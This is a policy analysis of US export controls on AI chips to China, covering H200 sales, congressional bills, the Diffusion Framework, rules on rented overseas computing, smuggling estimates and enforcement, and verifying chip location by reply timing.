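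The next, larger round began at the end of September, when BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to affiliates of listed firms. On October 9 China announced rare-earth controls that resembled America's rules on foreign-made goods. A company outside China would need Beijing's permission to export some products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. After he and Xi met in South Korea on October 30, China suspended the October controls for a year and the United States suspended the affiliates rule.

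Trump allowed sales of the H200 less than six weeks after that meeting. The evidence that he did so in exchange for rare earths is weaker than it is for the H20. Neither government has published an agreement that mentions the H200, and Reuters notes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for the sales for months. China also later stopped the chips at customs, which it would have been unlikely to do if it had bargained hard for them. In August 2025, the *Financial Times* had reported that Chinese officials wanted the United States to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, which would have helped Chinese chipmakers, whereas the H200 competes with their products.

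The two governments are still negotiating. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Trade Representative extended 178 exemptions from tariffs on Chinese goods until January 9, 2027, citing continuing discussions with China. BIS's suspension of the affiliates rule ends a day later. But BIS tightened its rules on rented computing and foundries in November, so the talks haven't prevented every new restriction.

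Bargaining has drawbacks even when it gets China to resume magnet exports. Beijing has learned that withholding a key material can lead Washington to loosen a security control, and it can try this again. Chip companies and their customers also have to guess how long any permission will last.

### The case for selling

Huang is the best-known advocate of selling to China, and Lutnick and other officials in the Trump administration have made similar arguments. Their main argument is that if Chinese developers keep using Nvidia's chips, they will keep improving software for an American platform, but if they can't get the chips, they will build up a Chinese platform that Huawei can then sell to the rest of the world. Most AI developers use CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving a large project from it to Huawei's equivalent takes time and skilled engineers. Lutnick said in July 2025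 that the aim was to sell China enough to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack".

Huang said in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", Technopolis News reports. He has also said that export restrictions spurred Chinese innovation. Supporters of this view can point to Huawei, which had little presence in AI chips before the United States began cutting off Chinese customers and now has a large, protected home market.

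The other argument is that sales to China pay for American research. In 2025 Nvidia estimated that China could be worth $50 billion to it that year, according to Alpha Spread's *NVIDIA Corp*, a summary of the company's results. That was a large sum compared with Nvidia's revenue at the time.

Nvidia now has much less need of Chinese sales to fund its research. Its revenue more than doubled in the year to October 2026 with few sales to China. In the quarter that ended in July, it returned $26 billion to shareholders, and it expected operating expenses, including research, of about $9 billion in the next quarter. Nvidia has enough money for research but too few chips to sell, so a factory slot used for a Chinese order could have gone to another customer. Losing Chinese sales may still hurt research at a smaller company, or at toolmakers such as ASML that earn a larger share of their revenue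 in China.

The software argument is stronger, but it holds only if China cooperates. Chinese officials can see the danger of depending on a foreign supplier, especially after Washington cut off the H20 without warning. They responded in 2026 by limiting purchases and, in June, drafting a $295 billion plan for AI data centers in China. If Beijing treats American chips as a temporary supplement, selling more of them won't produce much lasting dependence.

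China can also influence U.S. chip companies. PBS News' *Nvidia and China agreed to ‘non-public’ conditions for key technology, testimony shows* (2026) describes testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer that the company agreed to "non-public" conditions so that Chinese regulators would approve an important deal.

### The case against selling

Opponents of sales to China say Chinese developers lack computing power most, so the United States shouldn't supply it. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, take this view, as do several officials who worked on the 2022 controls, including Chris McGuire and Tarun Chhabra. Derek Scissors and Audrye Wong of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, accuse Washington of "protecting loopholes for China to exploit" in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (2026).

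Some of their best evidence comes from people who want the sales to go ahead. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his problem and that money never had been. Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that the growth of the leading AI labs is "limited by compute". Nvidia was talking about its big customers and investments, but there is no obvious reason Chinese labs would be different. The reported orders for two million H200s suggest that Chinese companies would have bought far more than either government allowed.

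Washington licensed 750,000 chips in May, nearly four times as many as xAI had in Colossus in March 2025. The 90,000 or so sold between late July and October would be enough for a sizeable training cluster, but American companies now buy chips in the millions.

Much of the disagreement is about whether American chips replace Chinese ones or add to China's supply. If Huawei could make as many good chips as Chinese companies wanted, an H200 sale would take business from Huawei and leave China's total computing power about the same. If Huawei can't, and Beijing makes companies buy whatever Huawei produces anyway, nearly every H200 adds to that total. Beijing's treatment of imports in 2026 looks more like the second case. It tried to reserve demand for Chinese chips while still letting some American ones in, which would make little sense if domestic supply were enough.

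The two sides also have different periods in mind. Huang's argument is about whose platform the world will use in ten years. His opponents expect AI to advance quickly and think an early lead could be decisive, so they care most about the next few years, for which their evidence is stronger than his.

### Congress tries to take the decision back

Congress first tried to put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones. The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to US customers before selling them to China or other countries of concern. The Senate included the act in its version of the annual defense bill in October 2025. According to The Business Times, Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support, and negotiators left it out of the final bill that December. The supply condition in BIS's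 January rule has a similar aim, but BIS decides how strictly to apply it and can repeal it.

The AI Overwatch Act, which Banks leads in the Senate, would go further by giving Congress a say in whether advanced chips can go to China and similar countries. In the version that Representative Brian Mast introduced in December 2025, the administration would notify Congress before licensing a sale, and Congress would have 30 days to block it. Congress has long had a similar power over arms sales, but the president can veto a resolution that blocks one, and Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way.

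The outright ban on Blackwell-class chips would therefore probably do more. It would last at least 18 months, down from two years in an earlier draft, according to Senator Jim Banks's office (*Tech*, 2026). BIS already presumes denial for these chips, but a president can change that policy, and in August 2025 Trump said he might let Nvidia sell China a weakened Blackwell. The ban would take that option out of the trade talks. It wouldn't stop BIS from considering H200 applications. If the bill becomes law in late December 2026, the ban could expire in June 2028, about seven months before Trump's term ends.

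The act is one of three chip measures in the defense bill for fiscal 2027. The other two are the MATCH Act, which deals with foreign chipmaking tools, and the Chip Security Act, which would make companies track their chips abroad. By July all three had support from both parties, but the defense bill didn't. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version that month over the war in Iran, and the House passed its own by only 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

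A scandal at Nvidia then gave the chip measures new momentum. Huang resigned in November after the disclosure of his affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a customer that US prosecutors are investigating over chip smuggling. US officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Nvidia reinstated Huang 11 days later, and he told Congress in early December that he hadn't shared sensitive information. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to let the three measures into the defense bill. His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

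Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that a senior House Republican released the final text of the defense bill on December 8, and that the House could vote on it within days. McGuire told them that the bill includes the 18-month bar and would make the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to AI chips. As of that day, the House and Senate still had to pass the bill and Trump had to sign it for it to become law.

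Chip companies are still fighting the chip measures proposed for the annual defense bill. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argues that Congress should pass the bill without measures that would harm the AI chip industry. But Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, and Trump wants the military spending. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace (*Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?*, 2026) that Trump would have to sign the bill almost regardless of what it contained. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, was more cautious. On December 3, before the bill's text came out, he put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65%.

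## Third countries and rented computing power

BIS's refusals apply to chips that would enter China or belong to Chinese companies. Until November 2026, a developer in Beijing could rent Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Malaysia without anyone applying for a license, even though BIS would almost certainly have refused to let that developer import the chips.

### Why renting was not exporting

Suppose a Malaysian company bought 10,000 Blackwell chips early in 2026 for a data center in Johor, the state next to Singapore. The chips were subject to US rules, but BIS didn't require licenses for Malaysia at the time, and the buyer had no parent company in an embargoed country. The company rented the chips to the Beijing developer, which sent its training data over the network, ran the training and downloaded the finished weights. The chips stayed in Malaysia after delivery. The headquarters test would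 have required a license if the developer had owned the chips in Johor, but it didn't apply to renting them.

BIS took this position long before anyone trained large language models. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces it to a January 2009 advisory opinion that found that providing computing capacity through the cloud isn't subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014. It treated software similarly, allowing a company to let foreigners use a program on its US server as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

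Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, said in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) that "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it." This is slightly overstated, because the end-use rules already restricted exports that the seller knew would support foreign weapons programs or military intelligence. But an ordinary commercial developer could rent as much computing power as it could pay for.

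### The Diffusion Framework

A week before it left office, the Biden administration tried to address rented computing power, along with several other problems. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a license to export chips in the upper performance band to any country, though exports to most countries had previously needed none. BIS cited risks ranging from diversion to powerful models falling into the wrong hands. It included exceptions so that many buyers would rarely have to apply.

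Companies from 18 partner economies had the easiest route, since they could keep buying chips without a license or quota after signing a one-time certificate. The 18 were Canada, the United Kingdom, Norway, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, plus the EU members Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. A company's headquarters also had to be in one of these economies, so the Frankfurt office of an Indian firm didn't qualify.

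The certificate limited how much computing power the buyer could rent to companies from outside the group. Without BIS's permission, the buyer could not rent them enough to train one of the most advanced models. The buyer could still rent out smaller amounts, including to Chinese companies.

BIS did not change its strict rules for arms-embargoed countries and Macau. Buyers everywhere else, from Poland to India to the United Arab Emirates (UAE), faced limits on quantity. The last column below shows each limit divided by the H100's TPP of 15,832.

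| Route | Who could use it | Limit | In H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception | Any one buyer, per year | 26.9 million TPP | About 1,700 |
| Country allocation | All other buyers in one country, 2025–2027 | 790 million TPP | About 49,900 |
| National validated end user | One approved company in one country, through 2027 | About 5.06 billion TPP | About 320,000 |
| Universal validated end user | An approved company from the US or a partner economy | Shares of the company's total computing power | No fixed number |

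A Brazilian university that wanted 1,000 H100s could use the low-volume exception, but the supplier would have to notify BIS in advance. The threshold for notice is 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s, according to a law-firm summary on JD Supra. A Brazilian cloud company that wanted 20,000 would need a license and would use up two-fifths of the country's three-year allocation. Governments that agreed to align their export controls and technology security with those of the United States could get twice the allocation.

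To buy in larger numbers, a company had to become a "validated end user", a status BIS had opened to data centers three months earlier. Under BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), officials vetted an operator once, and suppliers could then ship to it without a separate license each time. Applicants had to describe their physical and computer security, disclose their customers and accept inspections. An approved operator could move chips between its own approved sites in a country but couldn't pass them to another company.

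The Framework divided this status into universal and national versions. A company with universal status could build data centers in most of the world if it kept at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States and the partner economies, and no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. Companies from elsewhere could apply for national status, one country at a time.

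The Framework's control-list entry for model weights, 4E091, applied to models trained with 10^26 or more operations, unless the developer had published the weights. An American company would have needed a license to store weights covered by the entry on an Indian customer's servers. A user in India could still send requests to the same model over the internet, because BIS placed no new restrictions on such access.

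A country that put its whole quota of 49,900 H100s in one building could have trained a model at the threshold of 10^26 operations in about two months. This assumes that each chip ran at 40% of its peak of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which a developer might get in a real training run. BIS meant the quotas to allow any model "short of the frontier", and presumably expected the leading developers to have moved well past 10^26 by the time a country had bought that many chips.

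### Why the Framework had so few friends

Nvidia objected that the Framework would control technology already found in gaming computers. Oracle, a large American cloud company, predicted that the rules would give Chinese competitors much of the world market. Microsoft accepted the security standards but wanted the caps on quantity removed. It argued that customers in capped countries would doubt they could get enough chips and might turn to Chinese suppliers.

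These companies had a lot of sales at stake, which makes their complaints easier to dismiss than those from allied governments. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the partner list, which left out NATO members such as Poland, Portugal and Greece. On the day of the announcement, two European commissioners responded that EU countries should be able to buy American AI chips without limits. The list also divided the EU's single market, since a German company could buy chips freely but a Polish one couldn't.

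BIS had chosen partner countries that took measures against diversion and whose companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared interests. A government left off the list could reasonably ask which of these criteria it had not met.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would not enforce the Framework. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and demoted dozens of countries to second-tier status, and it promised a replacement. The Framework legally remained in place for the next 18 months, and Morrison Foerster says companies couldn't be sure which of its provisions still applied.

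### The Gulf agreements

In practice, individual deals took the Framework's place. On the day of the BIS announcement, Trump was in Saudi Arabia, where Nvidia agreed to supply Humain, a new state-owned AI company, with several hundred thousand chips over five years. Two days later, in Abu Dhabi, he and the UAE's president announced plans for a data center campus with five gigawatts of power. The Emirati AI company G42 would build it, and American companies would operate much of the computing.

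Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. Under the Framework, the UAE's ordinary allocation would have been about 49,900 H100s over three years. Comparing these figures somewhat overstates the change, because the Framework would also have let American companies with universal status place up to 7% of their total computing power there. But G42's reported share alone was about 100,000 chips a year, and those chips were newer than the H100.

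Chip exports to both countries still needed licenses, because BIS had applied its chip controls to their country group since 2023. Approvals were slow. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, subject to security and reporting requirements. Even if each GB300 is counted at the 36,000 TPP of the B200, a less powerful Blackwell chip, each company's approval would amount to 1.26 billion TPP, about 60% more than the Framework had allocated to an entire country through 2027.

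Supporters of these deals say that Gulf governments with money and electricity will build AI data centers anyway, and that the United States is better off if they use American chips under American conditions than if they buy from Huawei. Critics worry about putting so much computing power in countries that also have close ties to China. The merits of the deals depend heavily on their security conditions, but the two governments haven't published enough about them for outsiders to judge, whereas the Framework's requirements for companies were public.

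### Chinese developers go shopping abroad

The Gulf deals did not cover computing power rented elsewhere, a practice officials had known about for years. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those training large models, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to let BIS require licenses for remote access, but the Senate did not take it up that winter.

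The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI drew attention to the gap when its model Kimi K3 was good enough that people in Washington asked where the company had got its chips. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that a US agency was mapping how Chinese developers legally rent Nvidia chips overseas. According to China Money Network, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that summer that Moonshot had gained access to high-end chips in Thailand.

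By early November, Moonshot was also seeking Nvidia chips from European "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI computing, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026). Nvidia had itself begun to limit such rentals. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) describes a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers that the company imposed on its cloud partners abroad. After the subsequent scandal over Huang and Megaspeed, Chinese companies anticipated the consequences and rushed to reserve overseas capacity, according to *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (The Business Times, 2026).

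### The November 2026 rule

BIS released its rule on November 16, and it took effect three days later. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," said a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (Stan, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026). The rule's stated purpose is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

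BIS's new control applies to the chips rather than the rental contract. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers a controlled chip needs a license if they know it will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries. The rule applies worldwide, so it also covers Moonshot's search for computing power in Europe. A change of use counts as an in-country transfer, so a Johor operator that replaces a Korean tenant with Alibaba may need a license even though the chips do not move.

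"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

For the B200, the limit is about 333 chips, fewer than five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. If a Chinese customer rented 758 H100s and ran them at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, it would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The limit is therefore far below what a developer needs to train a leading model, though it allows experiments, training small models and serving a modest number of users.

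BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", so an operator can't stay under the limit by spreading one customer's work over several of them. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Sites without such links would apparently each get their own limit of 12,000,000.

That allowance is much more useful for running models than for training them. Data centers that train a model together would almost certainly count as linked. But an operator answering users' requests could put copies of a finished model at twenty independent sites, each under the limit. This would take twenty contracts, which a large Chinese company may be willing to arrange.

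The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media. Companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba use a large part of their AI chips for these systems, and restricting them would have hurt many businesses unrelated to advanced models. But a tenant can use the same chips to train a language model at night, and the operator would need to look closely at the tenant's activity to notice.

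Data centers inside the United States are another likely gap. Delivering a chip from a California warehouse to a Virginia data center isn't an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country. Under the wording Morrison Foerster describes, a Chinese company could still rent chips there without triggering the new requirement. American officials can inspect these data centers, which may be why this gap seemed less urgent.

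Data centers that were providing more than the limit to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". That wording is weaker than a ban, perhaps because continuing an existing rental involves no export or transfer. The threat is still serious for a company that needs new chips every year.

The new license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil doesn't apply to US-headquartered companies or their subsidiaries, as long as the exporter files monthly reports. Microsoft can therefore equip a data center in Johor without a license, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply for one. The exemption doesn't cover the rental limit, so Microsoft would still need a license to serve Chinese companies from Johor on a large scale.

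The rule formally rescinded most of the Framework, including several license exceptions and the control on model weights. The control list no longer has a specific entry that covers an American company sending the weights of its best model abroad. BIS kept the worldwide reach over foreign-made chips and an exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which lets companies ship chips for development, production and storage to any country not under an arms embargo.

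### Were the earlier rentals legal?

BIS also commented in the rule on the legal status of data centers that had already rented chips to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "significant but contestable" and advises companies to reassess their enforcement risk.

Operators can point to the advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014. They can also argue that Congress and the Commerce Department wouldn't have spent years trying to close this gap if large rentals had already needed a license.

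The government would probably do better to challenge particular rental arrangements than renting in general. Suppose a Singaporean company with few other customers bought thousands of chips to a Chinese firm's specifications, with that firm's money, and gave it full control of the machines. BIS could argue that the Chinese firm was the real recipient of the chips, so the 2023 headquarters test applied. That argument would be much weaker against a cloud company with hundreds of customers, one of them Chinese.

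The defense bill's provision on remote access would give future licensing a stronger legal basis. ECRA was written mainly for goods, software and technology, so a court might hesitate to read it as covering a service. However, a new statute wouldn't settle what the law meant in 2025.

### How operators, governments and developers have responded

Some data centers in Asia are looking for new tenants. In *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (2026), Stan quotes the head of Liquid Compute, which tracks the rental market, saying they are "trying to broker it into the US". The company's index put the rental price of a B300, another Blackwell chip, at $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 in late November, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That 7% fall is small for a market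 that had just lost many of its most eager customers. American developers are also short of chips, and they can use data centers in Johor remotely as easily as customers in Shenzhen can.

Smaller operators may find the change harder. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) reports that Chinese companies dominate the region's rental market and that the limit is low enough to cover almost any AI data center. Garcia Herrero expects the region's financiers to be among the losers. A lender that financed a building based on a long Chinese lease now needs BIS to grant a license or another tenant to pay as much.

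Malaysia has the most to lose. It attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (roughly $30 billion) in data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Southeast Asia's investment boom drew on both American and Chinese technology companies (Wen, 2026, *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*), and governments will find it harder to keep courting both.

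So far Malaysia has chosen to show Washington that it is cooperating. It has advised data center operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on US blacklists, including Megaspeed, CNA reports in *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). The advice is narrow, since most Chinese tenants aren't on a blacklist. Tenants can also be hard to identify. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in a Johor data center on behalf of Alibaba.

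Chinese developers expect delays. People familiar with Moonshot's plans told The Business Times that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost all its overseas computing power. Another developer, Z.AI, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. One person said the new rule could push the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

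These are forecasts by unnamed people, made a week after the rule took effect. Moonshot's forecast assumes a complete cutoff, but the rule allows small rentals, gives existing rentals until February and lets BIS grant licenses. Z.AI was already behind schedule because American companies have become better at preventing "distillation", in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Still, a Chinese developer has little to gain from telling customers and investors that its next model will be late, and the forecasts fit the rush to reserve capacity earlier in the month.

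Z.AI has released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If that proves true in practice, Z.AI can delay renting some of the computing power that a larger model would have needed.

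## Smuggling, enforcement and checking where chips are

Chinese companies that want their own chips but can't import them legally can buy smuggled ones. The trade is easy to find. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a study by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces.

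Diversion usually starts with a sale that looks legal. A company outside China orders servers and names itself or a local customer as the user. It then sends some or all of the servers to China, often through other intermediaries, so the manufacturer's records show only the first buyer. Jensen Huang told senators in December 2026 that Nvidia struggles to control this because the diversion probably happens at its "customer's customer's customer".

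CNAS describes two main smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up a working cloud company that buys chips in bulk from server makers and re-exports only some of them. These cloud companies are harder to catch because they have real data centers to show visitors. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* argues that evasion is probably more common than people suspect, since smugglers combine tactics that make one another harder to detect.

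### How many chips

CNAS (2023) forecast that Chinese buyers could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year. In a 2025 study, CNAS estimated that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS modeled the two routes and ran the model many times, each time drawing values such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders from ranges based on press reports. In the median estimate, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%.

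The main 2026 estimate is in *Diversion and resale*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. To count in H100-equivalents, it weights each chip by its 8-bit speed, so a B200 counts as about 2.3.

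Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. First, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that total to account for allegations that might be false and shipments that might not have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells.

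The first calculation depends most on the share of smuggling that is detected, which is largely a guess. Suppose 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China. If those are 25% of the total, Epoch AI's middle assumption, smugglers moved 600,000. If they are 10%, the total is 1.5 million, and if they are 80%, it is under 190,000. Epoch AI based its assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

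| Estimate | What it covers | Middle figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chips, 2024 | 140,000 | 20,000–800,000 |
| Epoch AI | Chips, 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000–440,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 123,000–388,000 |
| Epoch AI | Chips, 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000–751,000 |
| ChinaTalk | H100-equivalents through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | H100-equivalents through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

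The ranges come from Epoch AI's comparison. The three estimates aren't independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI modeled its dealer calculation on CNAS's. Epoch AI also narrowed its final range by averaging its two calculations, although some of the same chips probably appear in both. The real uncertainty is therefore likely wider than the table suggests.

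Even the low end is about three times the roughly 90,000 H200s that Nvidia legally sold to China between late July and October 2026, counting each H200 as one H100-equivalent. It is harder to say whether smuggling has grown since 2025. Washington has allowed some legal sales and prosecutors have disrupted several big operations, which should both reduce smuggling, but Beijing's limits on legal imports and the new restrictions on renting should increase it.

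Two cases account for almost 90% of the diverted chips in Epoch AI's count, and no court has ruled on either.

### Super Micro and Megaspeed

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, and two others with conspiring to divert Nvidia servers to China. The prosecutors allege that the defendants steered $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that couldn't have used so many, and that the company passed most of them on through brokers. Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. However, prosecutors gave both a value and dates only for shipments worth $510 million in April and May 2025.

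Prosecutors also allege that the conspirators showed US inspectors "dummy" servers, replicas of machines that had already gone to China, according to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

On December 8 prosecutors added a third current defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) accuses Shao of coordinating shipments and using his companies to hide that the orders were for customers in China and for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. It also alleges that some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military. Liaw is awaiting trial. Shao and the other defendant, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, are fugitives.

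According to press reports that Epoch AI used, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, but when Nvidia listed the equipment at the company's data centers, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Nobody has publicly accounted for the other roughly 50,000. They may have gone to China or been in storage or in transit, and Epoch AI's model allows that none were smuggled.

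Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, The Business Times reports. The new indictment appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked the company to smuggling, according to Oreskovic's *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026). The charges don't accuse Nvidia or Huang of direct involvement. Nvidia says it is cooperating with law enforcement, according to Combs's *Suspects conspired to divert Nvidia products to China, US Justice Department claims* (2026).

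Huang testified that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a do-not-ship list. Congress is still looking into his relationship with Megaspeed's former executive because it could have affected how strictly Nvidia checked a major customer.

The indictment also complicates the estimates. Epoch AI published its count in April, when the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases looked separate, and added them together. If some of the servers in the Super Micro case are also among Megaspeed's missing chips, the total counts them twice. If none are, Megaspeed may have played a larger part in the trade than its missing chips suggested.

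### Smaller cases

The cases that have gone further in court involve far fewer chips. Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner pleaded guilty in 2025 to smuggling Nvidia chips. Epoch AI, relying on the plea agreement, counts 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China, about 1% of what prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case.

Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers that media reports linked to Nvidia chips. Prosecutors said the case involved $390 million in transactions. Deceiving a supplier about who will use its servers can be a crime under local law, which gives US officials a way to get help from governments that have no chip controls of their own.

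### What BIS has to work with

When CNAS published its study in June 2025, BIS had a total budget of $191 million, including about $55 million for enforcing export controls. CNAS says that enforcement funding had fallen in real terms while the agency's duties grew. It calculates that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported deals. The White House had asked Congress to raise the agency's total budget by 64%, to $313 million, for the following year.

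*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the world total at 20.2 million frontier AI chips, using Epoch AI's data. BIS's 2025 enforcement budget was less than $3 per chip, and the agency also has to police every other controlled product. Most of the chips need little attention because they belong to well-known companies, but several million do need it. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to named owners and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

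Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellite images reliably reveal data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A buyer could put all of Hao Global's chips in an ordinary-looking building.

BIS also has few people abroad. As of 2023, it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, the region through which many of the diverted chips allegedly passed. More inspectors would help, but they would also need a way to tell real servers from the kind of dummies allegedly used.

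Violations of ECRA can bring civil fines of up to twice a deal's value, and criminal violations carry up to 20 years in prison. CNAS points out that several of the deals reported in 2024 could each have led to a fine of more than $200 million, which exceeds BIS's annual budget.

But the fines may not deter a smuggler who expects to get away with it. Epoch AI says smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so someone who diverts $100 million worth of servers might gain $50 million to $100 million. If they have a one in four chance of being caught and paying the maximum $200 million fine, the expected fine is $50 million. Prison is a stronger deterrent for people within reach of US courts, but it does much less to deter someone who stays in China.

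Raising the chance of getting caught would therefore probably deter smugglers more than raising the fines. CNAS suggests paying whistleblowers a share of the penalties, as the US securities regulator does. The regulator's program has led to at least $7 billion in penalties since 2011. CNAS also proposes requiring exporters to notify BIS whenever a controlled chip changes country or owner. CSIS proposes that the government certify chip distributors and require them to use approved shipping companies, which would report to BIS. Smugglers can also be caught long after a shipment, because one arrest can expose years of earlier shipments.

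### Timing a chip's reply

None of these measures lets BIS find out where a chip is today. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that export controls rely on officials being able to detect diversion after a sale but give them no way to do so. Location verification would provide one by estimating a chip's location from the time it takes to answer a message.

The chip contains a secret cryptographic key. A server in a known place sends it a random number, and the chip uses the key to sign the number and sends it back. The signature proves which chip answered, and the random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. The server measures how long the exchange took. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time limits how far away the chip can be:

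Maximum distance = signal speed × reply time ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because the signal makes a round trip. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond.

Suppose a company says its chips are in Johor, and a server in nearby Singapore gets a reply from one of them in 3 milliseconds. The signal can have traveled at most 600 kilometers through optical fiber in that time, so the chip is within 300 kilometers of the server. It can't be in China, because even the island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. A cautious verifier would use the speed of light in air, about 300,000 kilometers per second, in case part of the route is a radio link. That raises the limit to 450 kilometers, which is still far short of Hainan.

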